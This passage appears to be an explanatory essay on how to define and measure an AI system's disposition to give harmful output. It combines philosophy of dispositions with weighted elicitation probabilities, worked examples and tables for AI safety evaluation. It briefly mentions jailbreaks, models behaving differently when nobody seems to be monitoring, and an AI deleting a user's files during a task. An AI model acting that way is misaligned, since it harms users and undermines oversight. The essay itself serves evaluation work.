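# Defining and measuring an AI system's disposition to produce harmful output

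## What a disposition is, and how it can be hidden

AI developers and outside evaluators test systems before release for harmful output, such as working instructions for making a poison or code for breaking into a hospital's computers. These tests cover only a sample of possible requests. Suppose a system declines all ten thousand harmful requests in a test. Whoever decides whether to call it safe must still judge how it will respond to the millions of requests people will send later, in wordings and settings that no tester tried.

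Calling the system safe or dangerous makes a claim about its dispositions. A thing's disposition is how it would behave under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Philosophers usually give the example of a glass, which is fragile because it would break if struck, even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for forty years. The blow is the triggering condition, or stimulus, and the breaking is the manifestation, the behaviour that shows the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that, oddly, a thing seems able to have such properties whatever it actually does, so two objects can differ only in what they would do.

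A language model can have dispositions in the same sense. For example, it may be disposed to explain how to make a poison when someone presents the request as a scene in a novel. If so, it has this disposition before anyone asks. The harmful answer is the manifestation, and the trigger is the kind of situation in which the request arrives. An elicitation condition is one specific situation of that kind, with its exact wording, instructions, tools and surroundings.

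### Models, prompts, filters and training

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the program on data. A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. Software then picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

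A system prompt is text that the company running a service places before the user's messages. It usually gives the model a role and some rules. The model may behave quite differently under another system prompt, even though its parameters stay the same.

A safety filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that inspects the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It does not change the main model's parameters.

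In refusal training, developers train a model further until it tends to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effect remains when someone runs the model without the company's filter or system prompt.

An AI system has many parts, so an assessor has to say exactly which part or combination of parts has the disposition. That part or combination is the system under test. For example, a model alone may be disposed to answer a question about poisons, while the same model with its filter never delivers the answer to anyone.

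### The simple conditional analysis

In the 1920s and 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for the word "soluble": if something is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a lump of sugar that stays dry is soluble. Carnap accepted this gap, but many other philosophers did not. Someone assessing an AI system could not accept it either, because the requests that matter are the ones that haven't been tried.

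Later philosophers filled the gap with counterfactual conditionals, statements about what would happen if something were the case. The result is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

> A thing *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if: if *x* underwent *s* at *t*, *x* would give *r*.

*On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter, 2011) summarises the standard account of such conditionals. On this account, "if this glass fell, it would break" is true when the glass breaks in all the closest possible situations in which it falls, where "closest" means most like the actual situation.

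The analysis requires a stimulus and a response to be specified first. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) distinguishes translating an everyday word such as "fragile" or "poisonous" into the form "disposed to do this when that happens" from explaining what it is to have such a disposition. The word "dangerous", as people apply it to an AI system, needs the same translation before it can be analysed.

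### Finks

The counterexample that did most to discredit the simple analysis came from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994. Martin imagined a wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, and called the wire "live" if it was disposed to carry current when a conductor touched it. In one version, the wire is dead, but the device makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true, although the untouched wire lacks the disposition. In the other version, the wire is live, but the device makes it dead as soon as a conductor touches it. No current would flow, so the conditional is false, although the untouched wire has the disposition.

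A fink is something that removes or installs a disposition when the triggering condition arises. In the reverse cycle, a device makes a live wire dead when a conductor touches it. One may object that this needs magic, because if the device takes any time to act, current surely flows while the wire is still live and touching the conductor. Lewis answers that many manifestations take time to complete. If the relevant response is a current strong enough, for long enough, to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can stop the process halfway.

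Another defence of the simple analysis holds that a thing with a fink attached has a different disposition from the one it appears to have. Lewis responds with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of one particular glass, which is internally identical to others from the same production line. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he watches it and intends to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anything strikes it. His glass would not break if struck, yet the others are fragile. Lewis argues that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must share their dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too. He grants that the simple analysis has some appeal but finds the principle about duplicates more appealing.

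### Masks and mimics

Packing material provides a different kind of counterexample to the simple analysis. A glass wrapped in thick padding would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile. The padding blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass, without changing the glass itself. Something that blocks a disposition's manifestation while leaving the disposition in place is called a mask. The term goes back to Johnston's *How to speak of the colors* (1992). Alexander Bird, who developed the same objection in 1998, uses the term "antidotes".

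In *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, Schrenk (2010) recounts an example from Bird that is close to an engineered safeguard. A uranium pile above critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but a safety mechanism inserts boron rods into the pile whenever radioactivity rises, and the rods absorb the radiation.

Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, explains how finks and masks differ. A disposition normally manifests only when the thing has the properties that underlie the disposition and its surroundings are suitable. A fink removes those properties, while a mask leaves them intact and interferes with the surroundings. A mask can do this long before the trigger arrives, as when someone takes an antidote before the poison. The distinction is not always sharp, as Bird shows with an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If the man takes a fast-acting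 drug at the first irritation, and the drug changes the brain state that makes him irascible, he has finked his irascibility. If he stops himself from speaking, he has arguably only masked it. Some safeguards on AI systems are equally hard to classify as finks or masks.

The simple analysis also fails when a thing would break if struck but is not fragile. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, gives the example of a concrete block attached to an explosive that goes off if anything strikes the block. The block would shatter under a light tap, so the conditional is true, but the block is not fragile, even with the explosive attached. The explosive is a mimic, something that brings about the manifestation of a disposition in a thing that lacks it.

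### Lewis's repair

Martin concluded that dispositions resist analysis altogether. Lewis thought this an overreaction and set out to repair the conditional analysis. When a fragile glass breaks, the breaking is caused jointly by the blow and some property *B* of the glass, presumably a matter of its molecular structure. *B* is a causal basis for the glass's fragility, and different fragile things may have different bases. Lewis proposes that a thing is fragile if and only if it has some causal basis for fragility, and the rest of his analysis explains what a causal basis is.

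The causal basis *B* must be intrinsic, a property the thing has in itself and not through its relations to other things. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because his very large brother is neither, and anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt. If being someone's brother could serve as a causal basis, the disposition that makes Willie dangerous to mess with would be his own. Lewis thinks it obviously belongs to the brother. Anyone who calls an AI system dangerous likewise needs to identify what has the disposition.

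The thing must also keep *B* for long enough. The glass watched by the sorcerer would lose *B*, its weak structure, if something struck it, so the analysis has to consider a less likely case in which something strikes the glass and it keeps *B* until the process of breaking is over. The analysis can do this because two counterfactuals can be true together: if something struck the glass, it would lose *B*; and if something struck it and it kept *B*, it would break. The analysis can't hold everything about the glass fixed, because a glass whose whole internal state stayed constant under a blow could not bend or carry a shock wave, and so would never break.

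Nor is it enough that *B* is present when the glass breaks, since the colour of the glass is present too. *B* and the blow must jointly cause the breaking. Even that lets in one last fink. Suppose that breaking needs two properties, *B* and *B′*, and that the glass has only *B* but would acquire *B′* on being hit. *B* would then be one cause of the breaking, though the untouched glass is not fragile. Lewis therefore requires that *B* be the whole of the thing's own contribution to the cause. The reformed analysis, in slightly simplified wording, runs:

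> *x* is disposed at *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property *B* such that, for some later time *t′*, if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until *t′*, then *s* and *B* together would cause *r*, with no other intrinsic property of *x* needed to complete the cause.

Lewis's account handles finks in both directions. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it has the weak structure now, and a blow would break it if that structure stayed. A tough glass that another sorcerer would weaken at the moment of impact does not count as fragile, because it has no such structure now. The account also allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once. Lewis would say that a glass with a built-in mechanism for toughening itself under a blow is disposed both to break and not to break.

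### Why the repair fails for masks

The padded glass, however, keeps its weak structure before, during and after the blow. If something struck the glass and the structure stayed, the padding would absorb the blow, so under the reformed analysis the glass is not disposed to break. Lewis's extra clause does not help here because it only protects the causal basis, which a mask leaves intact.

Lewis saw the objection and thought it concerned only the choice of stimulus. He says a poison is a substance disposed to kill someone who swallows it *without its antidote*. One could instead say that it is disposed to kill and that antidotes mask the disposition, but he suspects that these are only two ways of recording the same facts. He handles mimics by specifying the response more exactly. In his example, the Hater of Styrofoam tears a foam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck.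 The dish breaks, but not through the direct process by which fragile things normally break, which the word "fragile" seems to require. Some other words don't require a direct process. Everyone calls HIV a lethal virus, although it kills by disabling the body's defences so that other infections can do the damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty here. An unpadded duplicate of the padded glass is surely disposed to break when struck. If duplicates share their dispositions, as Lewis insisted in the case of the sorcerer, the padded glass has that disposition too, and Lewis cannot say it has only the qualified disposition to break when struck without padding. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen avoid the conflict by giving up the principle that duplicates share their dispositions. In their view, the padded glass has lost the unqualified disposition and has only the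 qualified one. They can then keep the simple analysis for both finks and masks, but they must accept that a glass changes its dispositions whenever someone wraps it.

Bird raises two problems for adding "and no antidote is present" to the stimulus. First, dimercaprol counteracts arsenic but not snake venom. If a man full of dimercaprol dies of a cobra bite, the venom's power to kill explains his death, but a power to kill *in the absence of every antidote to any poison* cannot, because his blood contained an antidote to arsenic. Second, nobody knows all the antidotes. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues against Choi that, without a full list, the clause threatens to mean only "provided that nothing stops the thing from being fragile", which is circular. Busck Gundersen (2017) assessed several strategies for defending Lewis against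 masks and mimics and concluded that they either fail or threaten to make his amendments redundant.

Some of this dispute may well be only about how to describe the case, as Lewis says, since all parties agree about what the glass does with and without padding. The unknown antidotes raise a more substantive problem. A tester who reports that a model gives the recipe "when asked, provided nothing interferes" has to say what would count as interference, but cannot list every safeguard and accident in advance.

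### Against any single conditional

Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* that even a conditional immune to finks, masks and mimics would fail, because no single conditional has the right structure. They mainly criticise the strategy of making the stimulus ever more specific to exclude counterexamples. In an example that Vetter quotes, the stimulus for fragility becomes a fall on Earth from exactly one metre, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through a medium of a stated density.

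A sturdy concrete block might withstand almost anything but have one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it apart. Manley and Wasserman call this an Achilles' heel. If the specific conditional happens to describe that fall, it is true of the block, and the analysis wrongly classifies the block as fragile. Conversely, a delicate crystal glass might break in every sort of fall except one. If the conditional describes that one fall, the analysis wrongly classifies the glass as not fragile. Making the conditional more precise does not help, since the more precise conditional may still describe the exceptional fall.

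Both cases have counterparts among language models. One model might refuse to explain a poison unless the request is worded in one strange way, while another might explain it in response to nearly every wording except the one the testers used. A conditional about only one request could classify the first model as dangerous and the second as safe.

Dispositions also come in degrees. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, and what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in a kitchen. A conditional is only true or false, because it requires the response in all the closest situations and a single exception makes it false. It therefore cannot be used to measure how much more fragile one glass is than another, or to set different thresholds for fragility in aeronautics and in a kitchen. AI developers routinely make comparisons of degree, for example to find out whether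 a new model is more prone to harmful output than the old one.

Some dispositions have no particular trigger to put into the conditional. A radioactive atom is disposed to decay, and nothing has to set it off. A talkative person talks in many different situations. Similarly, an AI system working on a long task may produce something harmful that nobody requested.

When a disposition does have triggers, it usually has many, and Vetter shows why this is a problem for analysing it with a single conditional. A fragile glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls, when a soprano sings at it, or under steady pressure. If the analysis picks one trigger, such as a hammer blow, then breaking in a fall no longer counts as a manifestation of fragility. If it groups all the triggers under a word such as "stress", then the closest situation in which the glass undergoes stress may be a mild change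 of temperature that doesn't break it, which makes the conditional false even though the glass is fragile. Restricting the disposition to breaking when struck doesn't solve the problem, because blows range in strength from a tap upwards. Lewis's reformed analysis has the same problem, because it also gives each disposition one conditional, however carefully worded. Manley and Wasserman instead tie a disposition to what would happen in a suitable proportion of the many specific cases in which its trigger can occur.

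## Defining the disposition as a proportion of conditions

To state a disposition as a proportion, an assessor must first specify which system is under test, which outputs count as harmful, who grades them, and whether the claim concerns what the system can do or what it tends to do. Two assessors who make different choices may report different figures and both be right, because they are measuring different dispositions.

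### The system under test

In AI evaluation, "model" can refer to several things. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, list the bare model; the model running with its system prompt, sampling settings and safety filters; the model in a continuing exchange with users; and the full product with its search tools and fact-checkers. They treat each as a different system with its own dispositions. On this view, a model still has its disposition to produce harmful text when a filter blocks that text, and an assessor who tests the filtered product is testing a different system. They compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. An assessor can measure the fragility of the glass alone, or of the glass and box together, but should not confuse the two measurements.

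Voudouris and colleagues think the right choice of system depends on the purpose. They recommend that all evaluations cover the system people use, and add that safety evaluations may need to examine the bare model more thoroughly. A glass in a box can still break if someone shakes the box hard enough, so it helps to know both how fragile the glass is and how much shock the box absorbs. The bare model matters most when a company publishes its parameters, because anyone can then download them and run the model without the company's filter.

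Some tests measure people as well as the AI system. In an uplift test, a group of people tries to do something dangerous, such as hacking into a computer system, with an AI system's help. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result depends on the team's size, skills, motivation, and knowledge of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusal training. These factors may affect the result more than the AI system does. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. In their example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create it by itself.

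Harding and Sharadin define a language model more narrowly than most companies would, as only the core function that scores every possible next fragment of text. They treat everything else, including the rule for picking a fragment, the system prompt and the filters, as background conditions of the evaluation. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in all evaluations of that model. They would treat a complex arrangement of many chained calls to a model as a new model.

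An assessor can often describe the same test in two ways. If the filter stays on throughout, the assessor can define the system under test as the model with its filter, or as the bare model tested under conditions that all include a filter. The number of harmful outputs is the same under both descriptions. The choice matters when someone wants to know what happens with the filter off. If the filter is part of the system, switching it off produces a different system, which needs its own measurement. If the filter is part of the conditions, "filter off" is one more condition, and the assessor has to decide whether to include it and how much weight to give it.

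Assessors also need to state the rule the software uses to pick fragments. If it always picks the fragment with the highest score, a given request produces the same answer every time, apart from small irregularities in the computation. The chance of a harmful answer to that request is then either 0 or 1. If the software picks at random, weighted by the scores, the chance can be anything in between. Two assessors who use different rules can therefore get quite different results from identical parameters.

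### The harmful output and its grader

To test for an ability, an assessor needs situations in which it could appear and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A natural test would show him several vases, some of them forged, and count a success whenever his verdict matches what the testers already know. If they used only Yuan dynasty vases, his successes would be evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. An assessor who tests a model on recipes for harmless substances, to avoid handling dangerous ones, has the same problem.

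"Success" here means that the system produces the harmful output. If the assessor defines this output as working instructions for making a poison, it is still unclear how to count an answer that lists the ingredients without quantities, or one that confidently details a procedure that would produce nothing. The result also depends on the grader. A chemist might reject a procedure that doesn't work, while an untrained grader or another language model might accept anything that looks like a recipe. The chemist's figure would then describe a disposition to give working instructions, while the untrained grader's would also include text that only resembles them.

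The assessor should also say what counts as one output. An output may be a single answer, a whole conversation, or everything a system does during a task that lasts for hours. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation of twenty answers contains at least one harmful answer is about 0.02.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues regard both as dispositions and distinguish them by which features of the situation change the behaviour. Capabilities concern how success varies with the demands of the task, which for a cyberattack could include the number of steps and the novelty of the weakness to exploit. Propensities concern how behaviour varies with incentives and similar cues. For example, a system may behave differently when the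 prompt presents a harmful act as justified, when the user seems malicious, or when something suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

Harmful output often requires a model both to attempt an answer and to get it right. The chance that a model gives working instructions for a poison is the chance that it attempts an answer, multiplied by the chance that an attempted answer is correct. A model that attempts an answer half the time and gets 1 attempt in 500 right has an overall chance of 0.001. So does a model that attempts an answer 1 time in 500 and gets half its attempts right. The models need different precautions, because weakening the second model's tendency to refuse could make it up to 500 times more likely to give working instructions, while weakening the first model's could at most double its rate.

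In the crude form of Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They use quotation marks to remain neutral about whether models are agents. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, says that a model tries to do something when its output is best described as directed at doing it. On this analysis, a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that refuses has not tried. A model that refuses every request for a poison recipe and a model with no knowledge of chemistry may both score zero on a test of harmful output, but only the second lacks the capability.

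The word "reliably" helps with the problems this analysis might share with other conditionals, because it allows some failures. But someone then has to specify how often the model must succeed and on which problems, so the definition again depends on a proportion, this time of attempts. The analysis seems right as a definition of capability, but it does not measure how often the model would attempt the harmful task, which an assessor also needs to know to predict what will happen when people use the model.

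There are other ways to define a capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of open problems, separates claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. It suggests making such claims precise by naming a set of inputs over which the model's behaviour comes close to a given function, such as addition. Another option is to look inside the model for a circuit, a group of connected internal units that can carry out the function. By this definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit for addition, even if the circuit is never active. This resembles Lewis's causal basis. Finding such a circuit could show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not how often the model would use it.

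The proportion of all conditions in which a system produces harmful output, with refusals counted as harmless, measures the combined effect of capability and propensity. To measure capability alone, an assessor should count only the conditions in which the system makes an attempt.

### Manley and Wasserman's analysis

Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with many specific ones. Their analysis, which Vetter quotes in full, amounts to this:

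> *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* in a suitable proportion of the specific cases of *s*.

A specific case is one way the stimulus can occur, such as one kind of fall. For an AI system, it is an elicitation condition. The concrete block with one weak corner is not fragile, because it would break in very few of these cases. The crystal glass would break in nearly all of them, so it is fragile even though it survives one odd kind of fall. A glass wrapped in padding is also still fragile, because the relevant falls include many without padding.

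Manley and Wasserman first wrote "most" in place of "a suitable proportion". They changed it partly because people ascribe dispositions that are manifested less than half the time. In their example, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Whether a word such as "dangerous" applies depends on where the threshold for the proportion is set. The analysis also covers dispositions without a particular trigger. A talkative person, for example, would talk in a suitable proportion of situations of any kind.

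Under this definition, dispositions come in degrees and can be compared. If a champagne glass would break in 90 of 100 equally important kinds of fall and a tumbler in 60, the champagne glass is more fragile. A developer can compare two versions of a model in the same way. If the old version gives harmful output in 40 of 10,000 conditions and the new version in 25, the new version is less disposed to give harmful output over that set of conditions, even if it fails in a few that the old version handled safely.

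Manley and Wasserman noted in 2008 that counting cases is not enough if a thing only probably breaks in some of them. A case in which the probability of breaking is very high should add more to the thing's fragility than one in which it is only moderately high. Vetter cites their concerns about comparing proportions when she uses percentages, and she offers her own figures only as approximations.

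Counting cases is also a problem when they vary continuously, because there are infinitely many heights between one and two metres, and just as many between two and ten. To say that a glass breaks when dropped from "most" heights, someone has to decide how much weight to give each range of heights, for instance by weighting every metre equally.

A language model has a finite but enormous number of possible inputs. As Harding and Sharadin note, it has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments and usually a maximum input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of exactly 1,000 fragments, and almost all of them are gibberish. If every input counted equally, the proportion would mostly measure how the model responds to gibberish. The assessor therefore has to weight the conditions and decide how wide a range of them to include.

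### A defence of the single conditional

Not everyone thinks the single conditional has failed. In a 2011 reply to Manley and Wasserman, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa argue that counterexamples to particular conditional analyses do not show that every such analysis must fail. They compare this with the theory of knowledge, where Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but do not seem to have knowledge. His cases count against defining knowledge as justified true belief, but knowledge might still be a combination of conditions that includes something more.

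Bonevac, Dever and Sosa also argue that the objection depends on centring, an optional assumption about conditionals. Under strong centring, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is, so a conditional is true whenever both of its parts are true. For example, if someone drops the concrete block on its weak corner and it breaks, "if the block fell, it would break" is true at that moment. A philosopher who rejects centring does not have to accept this. Bonevac, Dever and Sosa add that a minor variant of Manley and Wasserman's counterexample is also a problem for the proportion analysis.

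*Minkish dispositions* partly defends the conditional. It argues that finks refute the conditional only as an analysis of the original disposition claim, but not as an analysis of the explicit statement that is supposed to capture that claim, such as "disposed to conduct electricity when touched".

If these defences succeed, some conditional may give the correct meaning of "fragile", but it would not let a developer compare two models by degree. A counterexample to the proportion analysis matters less to an assessor than to a philosopher of language, because the assessor can stipulate that a figure measures the proportion of certain conditions in which harm occurs, whether or not that proportion matches the everyday meaning of "disposed".

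### Vetter's objection from chance

Vetter accepts that dispositions are a matter of proportion, but she thinks Manley and Wasserman's account keeps too much of the older analysis. It still contains the word "would", which allows no exceptions among the closest situations.

Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. For each kind of fall, the closest situations include some in which the object survives, so there is no kind of fall in which it *would* break. The proportion is therefore zero, and the analysis wrongly implies that the object is not fragile. The crystal glass did not cause this problem because all its exceptions belonged to one kind of fall, and many other kinds outweighed it.

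Ordinary objects may also behave by chance. Vetter quotes the philosopher John Hawthorne, who points out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate always has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. Chance exceptions are routine in language models. If a model gave a poison recipe 99 times out of 100 under every condition, it would still have no disposition to give the recipe under the strict reading of "would".

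Manley and Wasserman considered replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter thinks this can solve the problem but has drawbacks that depend on what the phrase means. It might mean that the object has a high chance of breaking in all the closest situations. Then it no longer matters whether the object breaks in any of them, and the definition seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking instead of a disposition to break. Or it might mean that the object breaks in many of the closest situations. The definition then applies "many" twice, to the kinds of fall and to the situations within each kind. Either way, someone has to set two thresholds, one for the proportion of cases and one for the probability within a case. Vetter argues that supporters of these versions need to justify the extra complexity, though she does not claim to have refuted them.

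Her own remedy is to make each case completely specific by treating it as a centred world, a complete possible history of the world with a particular object and time picked out. The history includes what happens after the fall, so in each case the object either breaks or does not. Since no chance remains within a case, the analysis needs only one proportion. The object with a 99% chance of breaking therefore breaks in about 99% of the relevant cases and counts as fragile.

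One objection is that nobody could use conditionals about entire histories of the world when deciding how to handle a glass. Vetter replies that objects like hers may be rare. If they are, a glass that breaks in many completely specific cases will usually also break in many ordinary kinds of fall, and people can rely on that. This reply works less well for language models, where chance exceptions are normal. But it is enough for an assessor to know how often a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request, without knowing that it *would* give one.

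### The formula

For a language model, the elicitation probability already records how chance affects the output under one condition. The weighted proportion combines these probabilities across conditions:

> *D* = Σ *w*(*c*) × *p*(*c*)

Here *c* is an elicitation condition, *p*(*c*) is the probability that one sampled output under *c* is harmful, and *w*(*c*) is the weight of *c*. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Σ means the sum of the products over all conditions in the stated set. For example, suppose three conditions have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and *p*(*c*) values of 0, 0.01 and 0.5. The weighted proportion is 0 + 0.002 + 0.05, or 0.052, and most of it comes from the condition with the smallest weight.

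The formula gives a case more influence when harm is more probable in it, as Manley and Wasserman wanted. It also fits Vetter's remedy. Suppose that under condition *c* the random picks can turn out in 1,000 equally likely ways, 3 of which produce a harmful answer, so the elicitation probability is 0.003. A complete situation fixes both the condition and how the random picks turn out. If the 1,000 complete situations share the weight of *c* equally, the 3 harmful ones have a combined weight of 0.003 × *w*(*c*), which is what *c* contributes to the formula. The formula therefore gives the weighted proportion of complete situations in which the output is harmful. Vetter speaks only of a proportion of situations, so the weights are an addition to her account.

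Burden describes AI evaluation in similar terms. A task has many instances, such as mazes of different sizes, weighted by a distribution that may reflect how common each instance is or how important the evaluator considers it. A system's performance on an instance is its expected response, which is its average response over many attempts. If a harmful response scores 1 and any other response scores 0, the expected response is the elicitation probability. Averaging it over the distribution gives the weighted proportion.

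Voudouris and colleagues object to treating an average score as a measurement of a disposition, because it does not show which features of the situation cause the behaviour. They propose that assessors map how the probability of the behaviour changes as those features change. Their objection is a good reason to keep the individual elicitation probabilities as well as their average. The average is still useful, because a company that expects a million requests needs to estimate how many answers will be harmful.

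### Two systems with the same average

The weighted proportion can be the same for systems that behave very differently. In a hypothetical example with a large set of equally weighted conditions, System X has an elicitation probability of 0.001 in every condition. System Y always gives harmful output in 0.1% of the conditions and never in the rest. The weighted proportion for X is 0.001, and for Y it is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0, which is also 0.001.

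An alternative definition is the share of conditions in which the elicitation probability is above one half. This is a version of "would probably" in which "probably" means "more likely than not". The share is 0 for X, because no condition has a probability above one half, and 0.001 for Y.

The two systems also differ when a user repeats a condition. Over 1,000 independent repetitions of any condition, X has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of giving at least one harmful output. Repetition does not raise the chance of a harmful output from Y, because its output in a given condition is harmful either every time or never.

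| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted proportion | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of conditions with a probability above one half | 0 | 0.001 |
| Chance of harm in 1,000 repetitions of one randomly chosen condition | about 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of harm in 1,000 randomly chosen conditions, each tried once | about 63% | about 63% |
| Chance that two outputs in a row are harmful under one randomly chosen condition | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

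Suppose system X has a 0.001 probability of producing harmful output in every condition, while system Y always produces it in one condition in a thousand and never in the rest. A test that tries each condition once cannot distinguish the two, so the assessor has to repeat the conditions that produced harmful output. Y will produce it again every time, while X will do so only about once in a thousand repetitions. Grading errors can also make a harmless system look like X. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, a system that never produces harmful output will appear to have a 0.001 probability of doing so in every condition.

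For ordinary use by many people, the weighted proportion is the most useful measure. If the weights match how often people make each kind of request, both systems are expected to produce 1,000 harmful outputs per million requests. If each harmful output does roughly the same damage, the expected damage is also the same.

A user who keeps sending the same request is a greater risk with X. The assessor can measure this risk as the chance of at least one harmful output in *k* attempts, which for a single condition is 1 − (1 − *p*(*c*))^*k*, and can average this chance over the conditions in place of *p*(*c*). This measure suits cases in which one harmful answer is enough and the user can recognise it. Someone looking for a poison recipe can easily pick out one correct recipe from 999 refusals, but would find it much harder to pick it out from 999 wrong recipes that look just as convincing.

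The share of conditions above a threshold suits risks that require dependable behaviour. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses a similar threshold to define capability, counting a question as reliably solvable only if the model's probability of success reaches a stated level, so that lucky guesses do not count. A jailbreak that works every time is more useful to attackers than one that works occasionally. If someone publishes the wording of one of Y's harmful conditions, everyone who copies it will get harmful output, whereas a million people copying any single wording would get about 1,000 harmful outputs from X. However, Y's developer may be able to find and fix the faulty conditions, while X has no particular wording to fix.

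Dependable behaviour also matters when an AI system has to take several harmful steps to do serious damage. If an attack needs two harmful outputs in a row under the same condition, and the outputs are independent, the probability of completing it is the average of *p*(*c*)². Y is therefore a thousand times more likely than X to complete the attack, and the ratio grows with every further step.

Reporting only the share of conditions above a threshold can obscure serious risks, though. If a system has an elicitation probability of 0.4 in every condition, the share of conditions with a probability above one half is zero, yet the system gives harmful output in two out of five answers on average. An assessor who reports the share above a threshold should therefore report the weighted proportion too.

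## Choosing the elicitation conditions and their weights

A proportion is meaningful only if we state what it is a proportion of. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile object, such as a glass, breaks in at least 70% of the situations in which someone drops it. The same glass may break in under 1% of all the situations it could be in, because in most of them it is standing in a cupboard or someone is handling it with care. The first figure is based on a restricted set of conditions, which contains only drops, and the second on an unrestricted set, which contains situations of every kind.

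Figures for AI systems can differ even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two results for harassment. On a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had not handled well, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were unsafe. For conversations broadly like those in ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. Both can be correct, and OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average use.

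### Dropping the trigger from the definition

Vetter asks what Manley and Wasserman's "suitable proportion" of cases is supposed to be suitable for. If the proportion can be under 1% for one disposition and 70% for another, the phrase gives hardly any guidance.

Vetter's solution, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, is to remove the trigger from the definition. A glass then has a disposition to break, rather than a disposition to break *when dropped*, and the relevant cases are all the situations it could be in under the actual laws of nature. The proportion of these situations in which something must break to count as fragile is always low, but not every low proportion is enough, because even a sturdy brick breaks in a few. Something is fragile if it breaks in more of these situations than other things do.

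For a general-purpose model, the unrestricted set would include requests to translate a letter or plan a holiday as well as requests for poisons. The proportion of harmful outputs would be tiny even for a model that most people would call dangerous, and it would be useful mainly for comparing models on the same set. But the set would also include situations that a test restricted to harmful requests would miss, in which a model does harm that nobody requested, for example by deleting a user's files while tidying a folder.

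Manley and Wasserman object that some dispositions clearly include a trigger. Someone with an allergy, for example, is disposed to sneeze *when near flowers*. Vetter replies that philosophers largely invented the phrase "disposed to … if …", and that ordinary words such as "fragile" mention only the manifestation. Even if she is right about ordinary words, developers have a practical reason to track triggers. If they know that a model explains poisons when the request is presented as fiction, they can train it further on such requests. They couldn't identify those requests from a single low figure for all situations. An assessor can get both an overall figure and a figure for each type of request by dividing a wide set of conditions into those types and giving each type a weight.

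### Two assistants and two sets of weights

Suppose an assessor divides the requests to two assistants into three types. Ordinary requests make up 90% of use. In another 9%, the user offers a pretext, such as claiming to be a toxicologist. The remaining 1% are adversarial, meaning the user is trying to get around the assistant's refusal training.

| | Share of use | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
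| Elicitation probability, ordinary requests | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Elicitation probability, requests with a pretext | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Elicitation probability, adversarial requests | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Weighted proportion, by share of use | | 0.0033 | 0.0041 |
| Weighted proportion, equal weights | | 0.10 | 0.021 |

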